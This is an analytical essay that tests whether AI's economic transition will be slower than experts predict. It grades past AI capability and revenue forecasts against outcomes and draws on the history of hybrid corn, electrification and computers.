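In late 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote the essay *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with members of the *AI 2027* team. The two groups agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until there is "strong AGI", roughly meaning AI that can match humans in all areas. They expected AI to reach top scores on most existing benchmarks soon, but thought it might still fail regularly at mundane tasks. They agreed that strong AGI might not exist by the end of the decade, and that it would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it in the near future.

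*AI 2027* predicts that strong AGI will come soon and lead quickly to superintelligence, then to a transformed economy. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that strong AGI is near, and they expect limits outside the AI to keep slowing its effects as its abilities grow.

The essay suggests that the claim could also be partly right if the transition is slow until strong AGI arrives and fast afterwards. It would then disappoint company leaders first and shock the public later. In that case, slow adoption today is weak evidence for either side, because both expected it. If the *AI 2027* team's newer forecast, from November 2026, is right, the slow phase is nearly over.

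### Testing the claim's logic

The claim's meaning depends on which experts it refers to. If they are the AI Futures Project, "slower than experts predict" means only that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive after 2027. Erdil would agree, and so would nearly everyone who expects a slow transition. If they are the LEAP panel, it means that AGI will arrive after 2050. Erdil's median date is ten years too early for that, and so were the dates Patel gave in 2025. Most people with views similar to the claim expect AGI later than the most aggressive forecasters do, but sooner than the median expert does.

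A late arrival would not prove that experts were biased, either. As thezvi points out in *AI #194*, events should come later than a well-calibrated median half the time. They should come later than the most likely year even more often when the forecast has a long tail of late dates, as AGI forecasts usually do. The most likely year in *AI 2027* was earlier than its authors' medians, so the absence of AGI at the end of 2027 would be only modest evidence against them.

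The same reasoning limits how likely the claim can be, because the claim is true only if AGI arrives between the experts' date and the public's. Suppose the public expected AGI in 2065. The LEAP panel's median forecasts give a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065, assuming AGI comes this century. That leaves a 25% chance that it arrives between those dates, or 20% after accounting for the chance that it does not come this century (0.8 × 0.25). Someone who trusts the panel should therefore think the claim is probably false. Thinking it probable requires evidence that the experts' dates are too early, and that evidence is mixed.

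A forecast is not more likely to be right because it lies between two others. Averaging forecasts often helps because independent errors cancel out, but experts and the public may share an error, such as underestimating exponential growth. The midpoint also depends on which forecasts are the most extreme. If a company leader announced an even earlier date, the midpoint would move without any change in what AI can do.

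### A version that could fail

The claim is testable only if a forecaster names the milestone, the group of experts, the survey of the public and the date of both forecasts, and if both groups answer the same question. LEAP's published medians already allow three such tests.

| Milestone | Experts' median | Public's median | The claim is right if the result is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year AI completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2037 | 2031 to 2036 |
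| Share of American work hours that generative AI assists in 2030 | 18% | 10% | Between 10% and 18% |
| Share of ride-hailing trips in self-driving cars at the end of 2030 | 20% | 12% | Between 12% and 20% |

Each prediction can fail in either direction. If AI completes eight-hour tasks in 2027, as the trend in time horizons suggests it might, the first fails because progress was faster than both experts and the public expected. If AI assists with only 8% of work hours in 2030, the second fails because adoption was slower than even the public expected.

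A result just inside the range would be weak evidence about bias, so a stricter test could require both groups to miss by a set margin, such as two years or three percentage points. A better test would also use many milestones, chosen in advance and covering both AI's abilities and its use, and count how often the result falls between the two medians.

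## Whether past forecasts of AI came too early or too late

We can now check enough past AI forecasts to see whether they tend to be too early or too late. A forecast is too early if AI reaches the milestone later than predicted, and too late if AI reaches it sooner. The claim holds only if experts' forecasts are too early and the public's are too late.

### Forecasts for the end of 2025

Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast what AI would be able to do by the end of that year, and what effects it would have, in a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed the answers with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Five of the questions were about benchmarks related to AI research.

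| Benchmark | Best score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine learning problems (1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

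The median forecast was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too high on SWE-bench Verified, and too low on OSWorld and Cybench. The largest error was on Cybench. Based on respondents' comments, Epoch AI thinks some of them failed to extend the existing trend, while others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test.

The median forecast on FrontierMath was accurate partly by luck. While people were still submitting forecasts, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored about 24%, up from the previous best of 2%. The median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high after it.

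Most respondents came to the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X, and half of them expected machines that outperform workers at every task by 2030. The AI researchers in Grace and colleagues' survey gave 2047. If enthusiasts expected too much of AI in general, their benchmark forecasts should have been too high, but most weren't. However, respondents who expected such machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later, so a year of benchmark results can't show who is right about AGI. Some people expect AGI later because they doubt that benchmarks measure progress towards it, and they can forecast benchmarks as accurately as people who expect it sooner.

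Forecasts of AI's effects were further off. The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue (the current rate of sales, scaled up to a year) of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion that was several months old, when the correct figure was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew nearly fivefold from the correct figure. Tripling that figure gives only $19.2 billion.

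Some respondents also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On the benchmarks, 70–87% of these ranges contained it, but on revenue only 58% did. Revenue growth therefore surprised many of them even after they had allowed for error.

But the respondents overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who came third in the contest, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts had been somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue.

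### Panels of experts and superforecasters

LEAP's experts did much worse on coding. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years early. One reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, and that GPT-5.2 solved five while earlier models had solved a combined three of them. AI's ability therefore improved less than the score suggests, but the forecast was still far too low.

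The institute found the same error in a forecasting tournament it ran in 2022. Both experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Experts also gave AI only an 8.6% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters, who had the best record on other subjects, gave it 2.3%. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard in 2025 with 35 points out of 42, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026).

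Surveys of AI researchers have a mixed record. In a 2016 survey, 352 researchers forecast when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high school essay. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the forecasts after ChatGPT's release and judged them "just right" overall. Respondents to the 2022 survey did worse. They expected AI to take years to write a high school history essay, but ChatGPT could do it within months of the survey.

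Even forecasters who work closely with the measurements make these errors. In January 2026, when the best model's 50% time horizon was about five hours, Cotra forecast that the figure would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The next version of that model, released two and a half months after it, had a time horizon of about 12 hours, though this estimate was very uncertain (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours). By early March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, considered the forecast much too conservative. Later that year, Cotra's prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal also seemed to have failed, although Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026) calls that result more ambiguous than it first appeared.

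### Mathematics

Forecasters were furthest off in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers forecast when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). LEAP's experts gave a 20% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2030. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to thezvi's *AI #196*.

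The proof alone does not show that LEAP's experts were badly calibrated, because events with a 20% chance should happen one time in five. But the proof came more than three years before their deadline, and the AI researchers' median forecast was 28 years too late. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027. When Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted this kind of progress in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

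By October 2026, AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems. One improvement in mathematical ability beat all the forecasts at once, so these count as one failure of forecasting rather than hundreds. Todd had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea. Other people who expect AGI late may be relying on a similar gap. However, forecasters who were wrong about mathematics may still be right about other fields, because a computer can check a proof but can't check most professional work in the same way.

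### The eight-hour test

LEAP's question about when AI will reach 80% success on eight-hour software tasks allows a direct test of the claim. The median forecast was 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public, so if the claim is right, AI will reach that level between 2031 and 2036.

METR gives each model more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long a skilled person needs for each. It then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which that predicted chance is 80%. The Mythos preview's horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, published on May 8, 2026, was still the newest result on METR's page in August. Reaching eight hours would take about 1.4 more doublings (log₂(8/3.1) ≈ 1.37).

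| Time for the horizon to double | Date it reaches eight hours |
|---|---|
| 4 months, the AI Futures Project's faster estimate of the recent pace | October 2026 |
| 7 months, the pace from 2019 to 2025 | February 2027 |
| 3.4 years | Start of 2031 |
| 7.8 years | End of 2036 |

The claim is therefore right only if the doubling time lengthens from a few months to between 3.4 and 7.8 years. Whether AI passes eight hours in late 2026 or during 2027, the experts' date would be about three years too late, and the first half of the claim would be wrong for this milestone.

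The main risk to this conclusion is the measurement. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it used in May. A model with an 80% horizon of eight hours would have a 50% horizon several times longer, so its curve would depend on a few very long tasks. On November 20, METR published an update that includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, which could change a model's measured time horizon even if the model stays the same. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude from tests of public models that AI's abilities in AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

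Models did worse on the parts of the update that required judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

Passing the test would not mean that AI could do all of a professional's daily work, either. The people METR timed were new to each project, as a freelancer would be, and someone who knew the project would often need less time. METR's tasks are also more clearly defined than most professional work.

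OpenAI's figures for its own research are closer to real work. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. Across tasks of all lengths, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models. If success on the four-to-eight-hour tasks kept rising by 22 percentage points every seven months, it would reach 80% around the end of 2027 (45/22 × 7 ≈ 14 months). The last failures may be the hardest to fix, and the slower growth that Naam found at OpenAI suggests a later date. But even at a third of the recent rate, agents would reach 80% in 2030, the year LEAP's experts gave for METR's easier tasks.

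### Todd's scorecard

In March 2025, Benjamin Todd wrote an article for 80,000 Hours on whether AGI would arrive by 2030. He later compared forecasts by several groups with the progress made over the following 18 months. Most of the formal forecasts came from LEAP, which Todd had joined as a panelist.

| Group | Todd's verdict | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | Much too late | Expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026; they had $100 billion by July |
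| Public | Much too late | Expected an 80% time horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026; a model passed that in spring |
| AI experts | Too late, but by less | Expected AI to solve a famous mathematics problem around 2054 |
| AI company leaders | Slightly too early | Events they expected within six months took between six and 18 |
| AI Futures Project | Slightly too early | Progress ran at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027* |

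Todd's forecasts were mostly too late as well. Of five formal ones, three were within the range he had given and two were far too low. He expected a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but AI had scored 40% by the end of 2025 and reached 94% in September 2026. Todd explains that AI progress had sped up in 2024 and it was unclear whether the faster trend would last. He often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued.

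Todd's scorecard is biased toward finding underestimates because it includes forecasts that haven't reached their deadlines, and he does not correct for this. A forecast for 2030 can already have proved too low, as Todd's did on FrontierMath, but nobody can show that it was too high until 2030. Cotra's early review of forecasts for 2026 has the same problem. The AI Digest survey avoids it because all its questions had the same deadline, which has passed. Its respondents were roughly right about benchmarks, a less dramatic result than Todd's.

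The evidence is also narrow. Most of the examples are benchmarks and revenue, the 18 months fell in a period of unusually fast progress, and Todd graded his informal predictions himself. The verdict on company leaders depends on statements that were often vague, and their boldest forecasts are not yet due. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

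### How the AI Futures Project's dates moved

The *AI 2027* group has published its forecasts often enough for others to follow each change. The table gives Eli Lifland's median date for TED-AI, the group's strict version of AGI.

| Forecast made in | Median date | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2032 | – |
| April 2025 (*AI 2027* published) | 2031 | Two versions of the group's model gave early dates |
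| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to the model, and evidence that AI was slowing some programmers down |
| November 2025 | 2035 | First results from a new model |
| April 2026 | About mid-2033 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 (range across the group) | METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic |

In 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo also moved his forecasts earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median for an AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He lowered the 80% time horizon he thought such an AI would need from three years to one. In August he still gave only even odds that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. Three months later, Lifland and colleagues all thought it likely to arrive in 2027.

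The group also graded the scenario itself by estimating how fast real events were moving compared with the scenario. At 65% of the scenario's pace, for example, 13 months of predicted progress takes 20 months. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated 65% in February 2026 and later raised this to 75%. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated the pace at 70–90%.

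The scenario's accuracy varied widely by topic. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, well below the predicted 85%. Progress on the time horizon was either on schedule or about a third slower than predicted, depending on which curve is used. The graph the group published had an error, and progress matched the corrected curve much better. The scenario was furthest off on how much the public would care about AI, as was the AI Digest survey. It also predicted that China would bring its AI companies together into a single national effort by mid-2026, and there is no sign that this has happened.

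The authors chose how to combine these measures and graded their own work, so the overall percentage is only a rough guide. Still, it suggests that *AI 2027* was too early by months rather than decades. If AGI arrives by 2028, Lifland's median of 2031 was too late, and the 2025 revisions made it less accurate by moving it to 2035.

Lifland's dates moved later in 2025 and earlier in 2026, which counts against a constant bias, because a forecaster who always erred in one direction would keep correcting in the other. But a median that can move about seven years earlier within twelve months was never precise enough to support a plan that depended on the exact year. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi argues that many of the November revisions only corrected an earlier failure to account for what Anthropic and OpenAI had been reporting about their own progress.

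### Forecasts that came too early

#### Herbert Simon

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Four decades after that deadline passed in 1985, no machine could. In 1958 Simon and his colleague Allen Newell had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997.

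Simon was wrong about what machines would be able to do, so slow adoption can't explain his error. Unlike forecasters now, he did not have decades of benchmark results to extend, so his mistake is weak evidence about forecasts based on a measured trend. But it does show that a leading expert can be wrong about AGI by more than forty years.

#### Radiologists

In 2016 Hinton advised people to stop training radiologists because he expected deep learning to outperform them within five years, though he added that it might take ten. AI Forecast Ledger marks the prediction as missed. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places. That year Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

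Besides reading scans, radiologists talk to patients and other doctors, decide which scans to take and answer for the diagnosis. Hinton drew a conclusion about the whole occupation from a forecast about one task. If people had followed his advice and chosen other careers, hospitals would now be short of radiologists, who take years to train.

#### Self-driving cars

In 2012 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said that ordinary people would be able to experience self-driving cars within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, opened a driverless service to the public in the Phoenix area in 2020. By early 2026 it provided more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas.

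Brin's forecast was therefore about three years too early for Phoenix, but much further off for most of the world, where nobody can yet hail a self-driving car. Much of this delay came from the limits of the technology, although people often blame regulation or slow adoption. A car that drives safely on the wide, dry streets of Phoenix may not cope with snow or an unfamiliar city. Waymo has had to test and extend the technology in each new place, so it has been developed and adopted at the same time. LEAP's experts may be repeating Brin's error in expecting self-driving cars to provide 20% of ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030. The superforecasters' estimate of 8% is more cautious, but they have been too cautious about AI before.

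#### Company leaders

Some of the dates that AI company leaders predicted have already passed. Musk expected AI to be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce that year. In March 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. AI Forecast Ledger counts all three as misses. Of the five forecasts it had settled by August 2026, only the one about the Mathematical Olympiad came true. But the ledger tracks the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be the least careful, and five results are too few to support much of a conclusion.

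Amodei's forecast about code also looks more accurate now than it did at first. Narayanan noted that by September 2026, AI was writing almost all the code at many companies. The change Amodei expected within six months had taken about 18 at those companies, which is the upper end of the delay Todd found for company leaders in general.

It is still unclear when AGI itself will arrive. Amodei expected it by 2026 or 2027. With less than a month of 2026 left, AI still does poorly at designing useful tests for METR's researchers and fails at most of the longer research tasks inside OpenAI. AGI will almost certainly not arrive in 2026, and its arrival in 2027 would require the rapid acceleration that the AI Futures Project expects.

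### Whether errors about ability differ from errors about use

These examples suggest that people expect new abilities too late and their effects too early. A Metaculus forecasting tournament that Open Philanthropy reviewed fits this pattern. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated other signs of progress, including, to a smaller extent, economic ones. Hanania argues in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that people who said AI would improve very quickly have been right, and that this makes it stranger that the job losses and economic growth have not followed.

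Some forecasts of AI's abilities were clearly too early. Simon's were decades too early, Musk's came too early in 2025, and the AI Digest's respondents overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. But since about 2022, when AI began improving faster than past experience suggested, most mistaken forecasts of ability have been too late. If progress slowed, forecasters who extend the recent trend would start to be too early again.

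Revenue is the more serious exception, because customers pay for AI in order to use it. The AI Digest's respondents underestimated revenue by almost half, despite being among the people most confident about AI. Superforecasters underestimated it again in 2026. So did *AI 2027*, which had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. LEAP's panelists also underestimated how much people would use AI at work. Todd reports that most expected it to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, but that it actually assisted with 5.7%.

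However, revenue can grow very quickly without many organisations changing how they work. Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year by February 2026, nine months after its release. Programmers can start using such a tool immediately, and a few of them can use an enormous amount. At list prices, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October 2026. A customer who paid that much for 20 working days would bring in the same revenue as 2,400 people paying $20 for a monthly subscription.

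The pattern therefore holds only in a narrower form. Forecasts of use have been too late where a customer could buy AI and start working with it, and too early where people other than the customer also had to change what they did, as with hospitals and road transport. This distinction matters more for the claim than the one between ability and use, because transforming the economy requires changes by people other than the customer.

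Even the narrower pattern may partly reflect which forecasts people remember. Most of the forecasts that were too early are bold statements by famous individuals, and most of those that were too late are survey medians. If asked about benchmarks, Hinton and Musk might have been too early there as well, and a panel of radiologists surveyed in 2016 might have been right about their own jobs. The AI Digest survey asked the same people both kinds of question, but it included only one question about revenue and one about public concern.

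Very few forecasts of large economic effects from AI have reached their target dates. *2025 in AI predictions* found a cluster of people who expect such effects by 2030, and their forecasts will test the claim much more directly than any benchmark has.

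## How long earlier technologies took to spread and pay off

People who expect AI to take decades to transform the economy argue mainly from the history of other technologies. There were two kinds of delay, one before people used a technology widely and another before it raised productivity, which is output per worker or per unit of all inputs. Estimates of the first delay range from a few years to more than a century, depending on the technology and what counts as adoption.

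### Hybrid corn

Hybrid corn is the classic case of how a technology spreads. Breeders produce it by crossing inbred lines, and it yields more than the older varieties, which farmers let the wind pollinate. Farmers who plant it have to buy new seed every year instead of saving their own.

Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross reported in *Acceptance and diffusion of hybrid corn seed in two Iowa communities* that practically all Iowa farmers were using hybrid seed little more than ten years after it left the experimental stage in about 1927. For the study, Gross interviewed 300 farmers in Scranton and Grand Junction, according to Iowa State University's *Changing How We Understand Change*. Farmers had usually first heard of the seed from salesmen, but their neighbours were the main influence in persuading them to try it.

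The economist Zvi Griliches wanted to know why some regions switched to hybrid corn earlier and faster than others. In *Hybrid Corn* (1957), he fitted an S-curve to the adoption figures for each state and farming district. Each curve summarized a region's history in three numbers: when hybrids arrived, how fast they spread, and what share of the corn crop they eventually made up.

Griliches's *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (1960) uses profit to explain much of the variation between areas in when hybrid corn became available, how quickly farmers adopted it, and how much of their corn land it eventually covered. Parts of Iowa had planted a tenth of their corn with hybrids by 1936, while parts of Alabama and Georgia did not reach that share until after 1948. Breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each area, and seed companies started where they could sell the most seed.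 Good hybrids for the South only began to appear in the mid-1940s, so southern farmers adopted them later partly because they had lacked suitable seed.

Once farmers could buy hybrid corn seed, it spread fastest where they gained most from it. Hybrids yielded 15 to 20% more almost everywhere. That meant 7.5 to 10 extra bushels an acre for a farmer who had been harvesting 50, but only 3 to 4 for one who had been harvesting 20. Large gains were also easier to notice, which mattered because almost every farmer tried hybrids on only part of their land at first. On the western edge of the Corn Belt, where yields were low and unpredictable, hybrids levelled off at 30 to 60% of the corn.

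Sutch (2008), in *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests*, doubts that profit started the spread of hybrid corn. Hybrids beat the older varieties in nearly all of Iowa's yield trials, but Sutch argues that they still had no clear economic advantage in 1936. On this account, the earliest adopters were responding to a campaign by the US Department of Agriculture, whose head, Henry Wallace, had founded the most prominent hybrid seed company and still had a financial interest in it. The droughts of 1934 and 1936 then persuaded other farmers, because one hybrid variety withstood them well. Sutch agrees that better hybrids explain why adoption continued. But if Sutch is right about the early years, when a technology takes off can depend on promotion and bad weather as well as on the technology's merits.

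### The logistic curve

The S-curve that Griliches used is called the logistic curve. If s is the share of possible users who have adopted a technology by year t, then

s = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

K is the ceiling, m is the year when adoption reaches half the ceiling, and r is the growth rate. If the ceiling is 100%, the ratio of users to non-users grows exponentially at the rate r. The ratio is 1 to 9 at 10% adoption and 9 to 1 at 90%, an 81-fold increase, so going from 10% to 90% takes ln(81)/r years, or about 4.4/r. This is about 29 years if r is 0.15 and about 9 years if r is 0.5. In Iowa, hybrids went from 0.7% of corn acreage in 1933 to 99.5% in 1943, according to figures Sutch cites. That implies an r of about 1, and little more than four years between 10% and 90%.

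Imitation is one possible reason for the shape. Mansfield (1961), in *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation*, developed a simple model of how techniques spread from firm to firm and tested it on twelve innovations in four industries. The industries were coal, steel, brewing and railways, and most of the innovations required firms to buy new equipment, according to Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*

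In a model of this kind, a firm becomes more likely to adopt a technique as more firms use it. Suppose a non-user's chance of adopting it each year is half the share of firms already using it. When 10% of firms use the technique, 5% of the other 90% adopt it that year, which adds 4.5 percentage points to the share. At 50%, 25% of the other 50% adopt it, which adds 12.5 points. At 90%, 45% of the other 10% adopt it, which adds 4.5 points. Adoption roughly follows a logistic curve with a growth rate, r, of 0.5.

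Another explanation that Fink and colleagues describe is that firms differ in size, skills and other ways that make the technology worth buying sooner for some than for others. Both explanations can produce an S-curve, so the shape alone does not show why adoption is slow or what would speed it up. For instance, publicity could help if firms are waiting to see others succeed, but it probably won't if the technology does not yet suit them.

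The curve is also difficult to forecast with, because it is hard to estimate the ceiling from early figures. Suppose 1% of people use a technology and r is 0.5. After four years, adoption will be 6.9% if the ceiling is 100% and 5.6% if the ceiling is 20%, a difference that a survey could easily miss. After eight years, it will be 36% with the higher ceiling and 15% with the lower one.

Griliches later admitted he was not entirely happy with a curve in which adoption depends only on time. In an appendix to his thesis, he had explored an alternative in which the rate of adoption depended directly on profitability. Such an approach suits a technology that, like hybrid corn, becomes more useful as it spreads.

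### Adoption lags across countries

Most technologies take far longer to reach the whole world than hybrid corn took to cover Iowa. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. The lag varied widely, with a standard deviation of 39 years around a mean of 47 in the paper's 2008 version. Differences between technologies accounted for 54% of the variance, and differences between countries for 18%.

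These lags end when a technology arrives in a country, which can be long before most people there use it. Researchers often lack records of the first use, so they infer the date from how use grew later. Use typically grows very quickly at first, then settles towards a steady trend. If growth is still slowing sharply in one country but has already settled in another, the technology probably reached the first country later.

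In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2017), Comin and Mestieri applied a similar method to 25 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 42 years. Fink and colleagues added mobile networks and green energy. The table combines some of their estimates.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanised spindles | 1779 | 130 years | Comin and Mestieri |
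| Telephone | 1876 | 49 years | Comin and Mestieri |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 years | Comin and Mestieri |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 years | Fink and colleagues |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years | Comin and Mestieri |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 years | Fink and colleagues |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years | Comin and Mestieri |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years | Fink and colleagues |

The lag between a technology's invention and its adoption has become much shorter, and Comin and Hobijn found that this began long before digital technology. But a recent invention can still take decades to spread, as solar power and electric cars did. Both were expensive for a long time and needed new infrastructure or public support.

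The lag between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country has fallen fastest in poorer countries. Comin and Mestieri's estimated trends imply that a technology invented in 1820 typically took 37 years to reach a Western country and 79 years to reach a non-Western one. For a technology invented in 1983, the lags are 11 and 14 years.

Countries outside the West use technologies 47% as intensively as Western countries on average, and the gap is wider for more recent inventions. Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that of other countries in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. Comin and Mestieri calculate that differences in when technologies arrived and how much people used them account for about three quarters of the increase. A technology can therefore reach a country quickly and still do relatively little for its economy.

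Mobile networks may be an exception. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use 4G 35% more intensively than advanced ones. But their data include everyone who lives within range of a network, even people without a phone, so the estimate is better evidence of access than of use.

Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that technologies do not follow the logistic S-curve when measured by how much people use them. A household that gets electricity for its lamps may buy a refrigerator ten years later and an air conditioner after that, so electricity use can keep growing long after every home has a connection.

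### Electric motors in factories

Hybrid corn took decades to have its full effect. American yields averaged about 25 bushels an acre before 1936 and 135 in 2000–2002, according to Sutch. Most of the gain came after farmers had adopted the seed, because seed companies kept improving their hybrids and farmers needed synthetic fertiliser and tractors to get the most from them.

The economic historian Paul David made electricity the best-known example of such a delay. Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882. David (1990) notes that in 1899 only 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors made up less than 5% of the capacity for driving factory machines. Both figures took roughly two more decades to reach 50%.

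The design of steam-powered factories helps explain the delay. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how a single engine usually turned long metal shafts that ran under the ceiling of every floor, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. All the shafts turned all day, however few machines were in use. If the engine broke down, the whole factory could stop. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even if this meant moving materials back and forth. According to History News Network, owners built multi-story factories around the engine.

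Electrification then took place in three main steps.

1. **Replacing the engine.** Owners installed a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms in this way. The mill could now use power from a dam upriver, but the work inside it hardly changed.
2. **Dividing the machines into groups.** From the 1890s, some factories gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. They wasted less power on friction and no longer had to turn every shaft in the building to run a few machines.
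3. **Giving each machine its own motor.** This system, called unit drive, removed the need for overhead shafts. Factories could be lighter, single-storey buildings, and managers could arrange machines in the order that suited the work, as Buteau, in *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, explains.

The largest gains came from the last step, which factories started adopting in the 1920s. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* quotes David's explanation that owners waited because they could not profitably replace steam-era factories that still worked. Suppose an old factory costs $100,000 a year to run, and an electric one would cost $75,000 a year to run and $400,000 to build. If the owner borrows at 10%, the new factory saves $25,000 a year but adds $40,000 in interest, so the owner does better to wait until the old building wears out.

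Factory electrification eventually brought large productivity gains. Devine reports that output per hour in manufacturing grew by 1.3% a year before 1919 and 3.1% a year afterwards, and his figures show a rise of 72% between 1919 and 1929 alone. Output per unit of capital, which had been falling for forty years, also began to rise. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) links this surge to the electrified factory, which saved capital as well as labour. By 1929, roughly 45 years after a factory first used an electric motor, motors made up about 78% of the capacity for driving machines.

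Slow reorganisation probably does not explain the whole delay. Until 1885 most motors had less than one horsepower, and in 1891 large factories could still run their machines more cheaply with steam. Many owners who kept their steam engines in the 1890s were therefore choosing the better technology, as were southern farmers who kept their existing seed before breeders produced hybrids for the South. Part of what looks like slow adoption was time spent improving the technology. Management and the labour market also changed after the First World War, so it is hard to know how much of the surge in productivity came from electricity.

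### The computer paradox

In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in the *New York Times Book Review* that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists call this the Solow paradox (Reed College, *Case of the Day*). American output per hour grew by 3.4% a year between 1948 and 1973, but by only 1.2% a year between 1979 and 1997 (*Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*, Issues in Science and Technology).

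David replied that people could have made the same complaint about electric generators in 1900. If computers were like electricity, companies would benefit from them only after reorganising their work. A less hopeful explanation for the paradox was that statisticians measured productivity poorly in services, where many of the computers were. If so, companies might already be benefiting without any sign of it in the figures.

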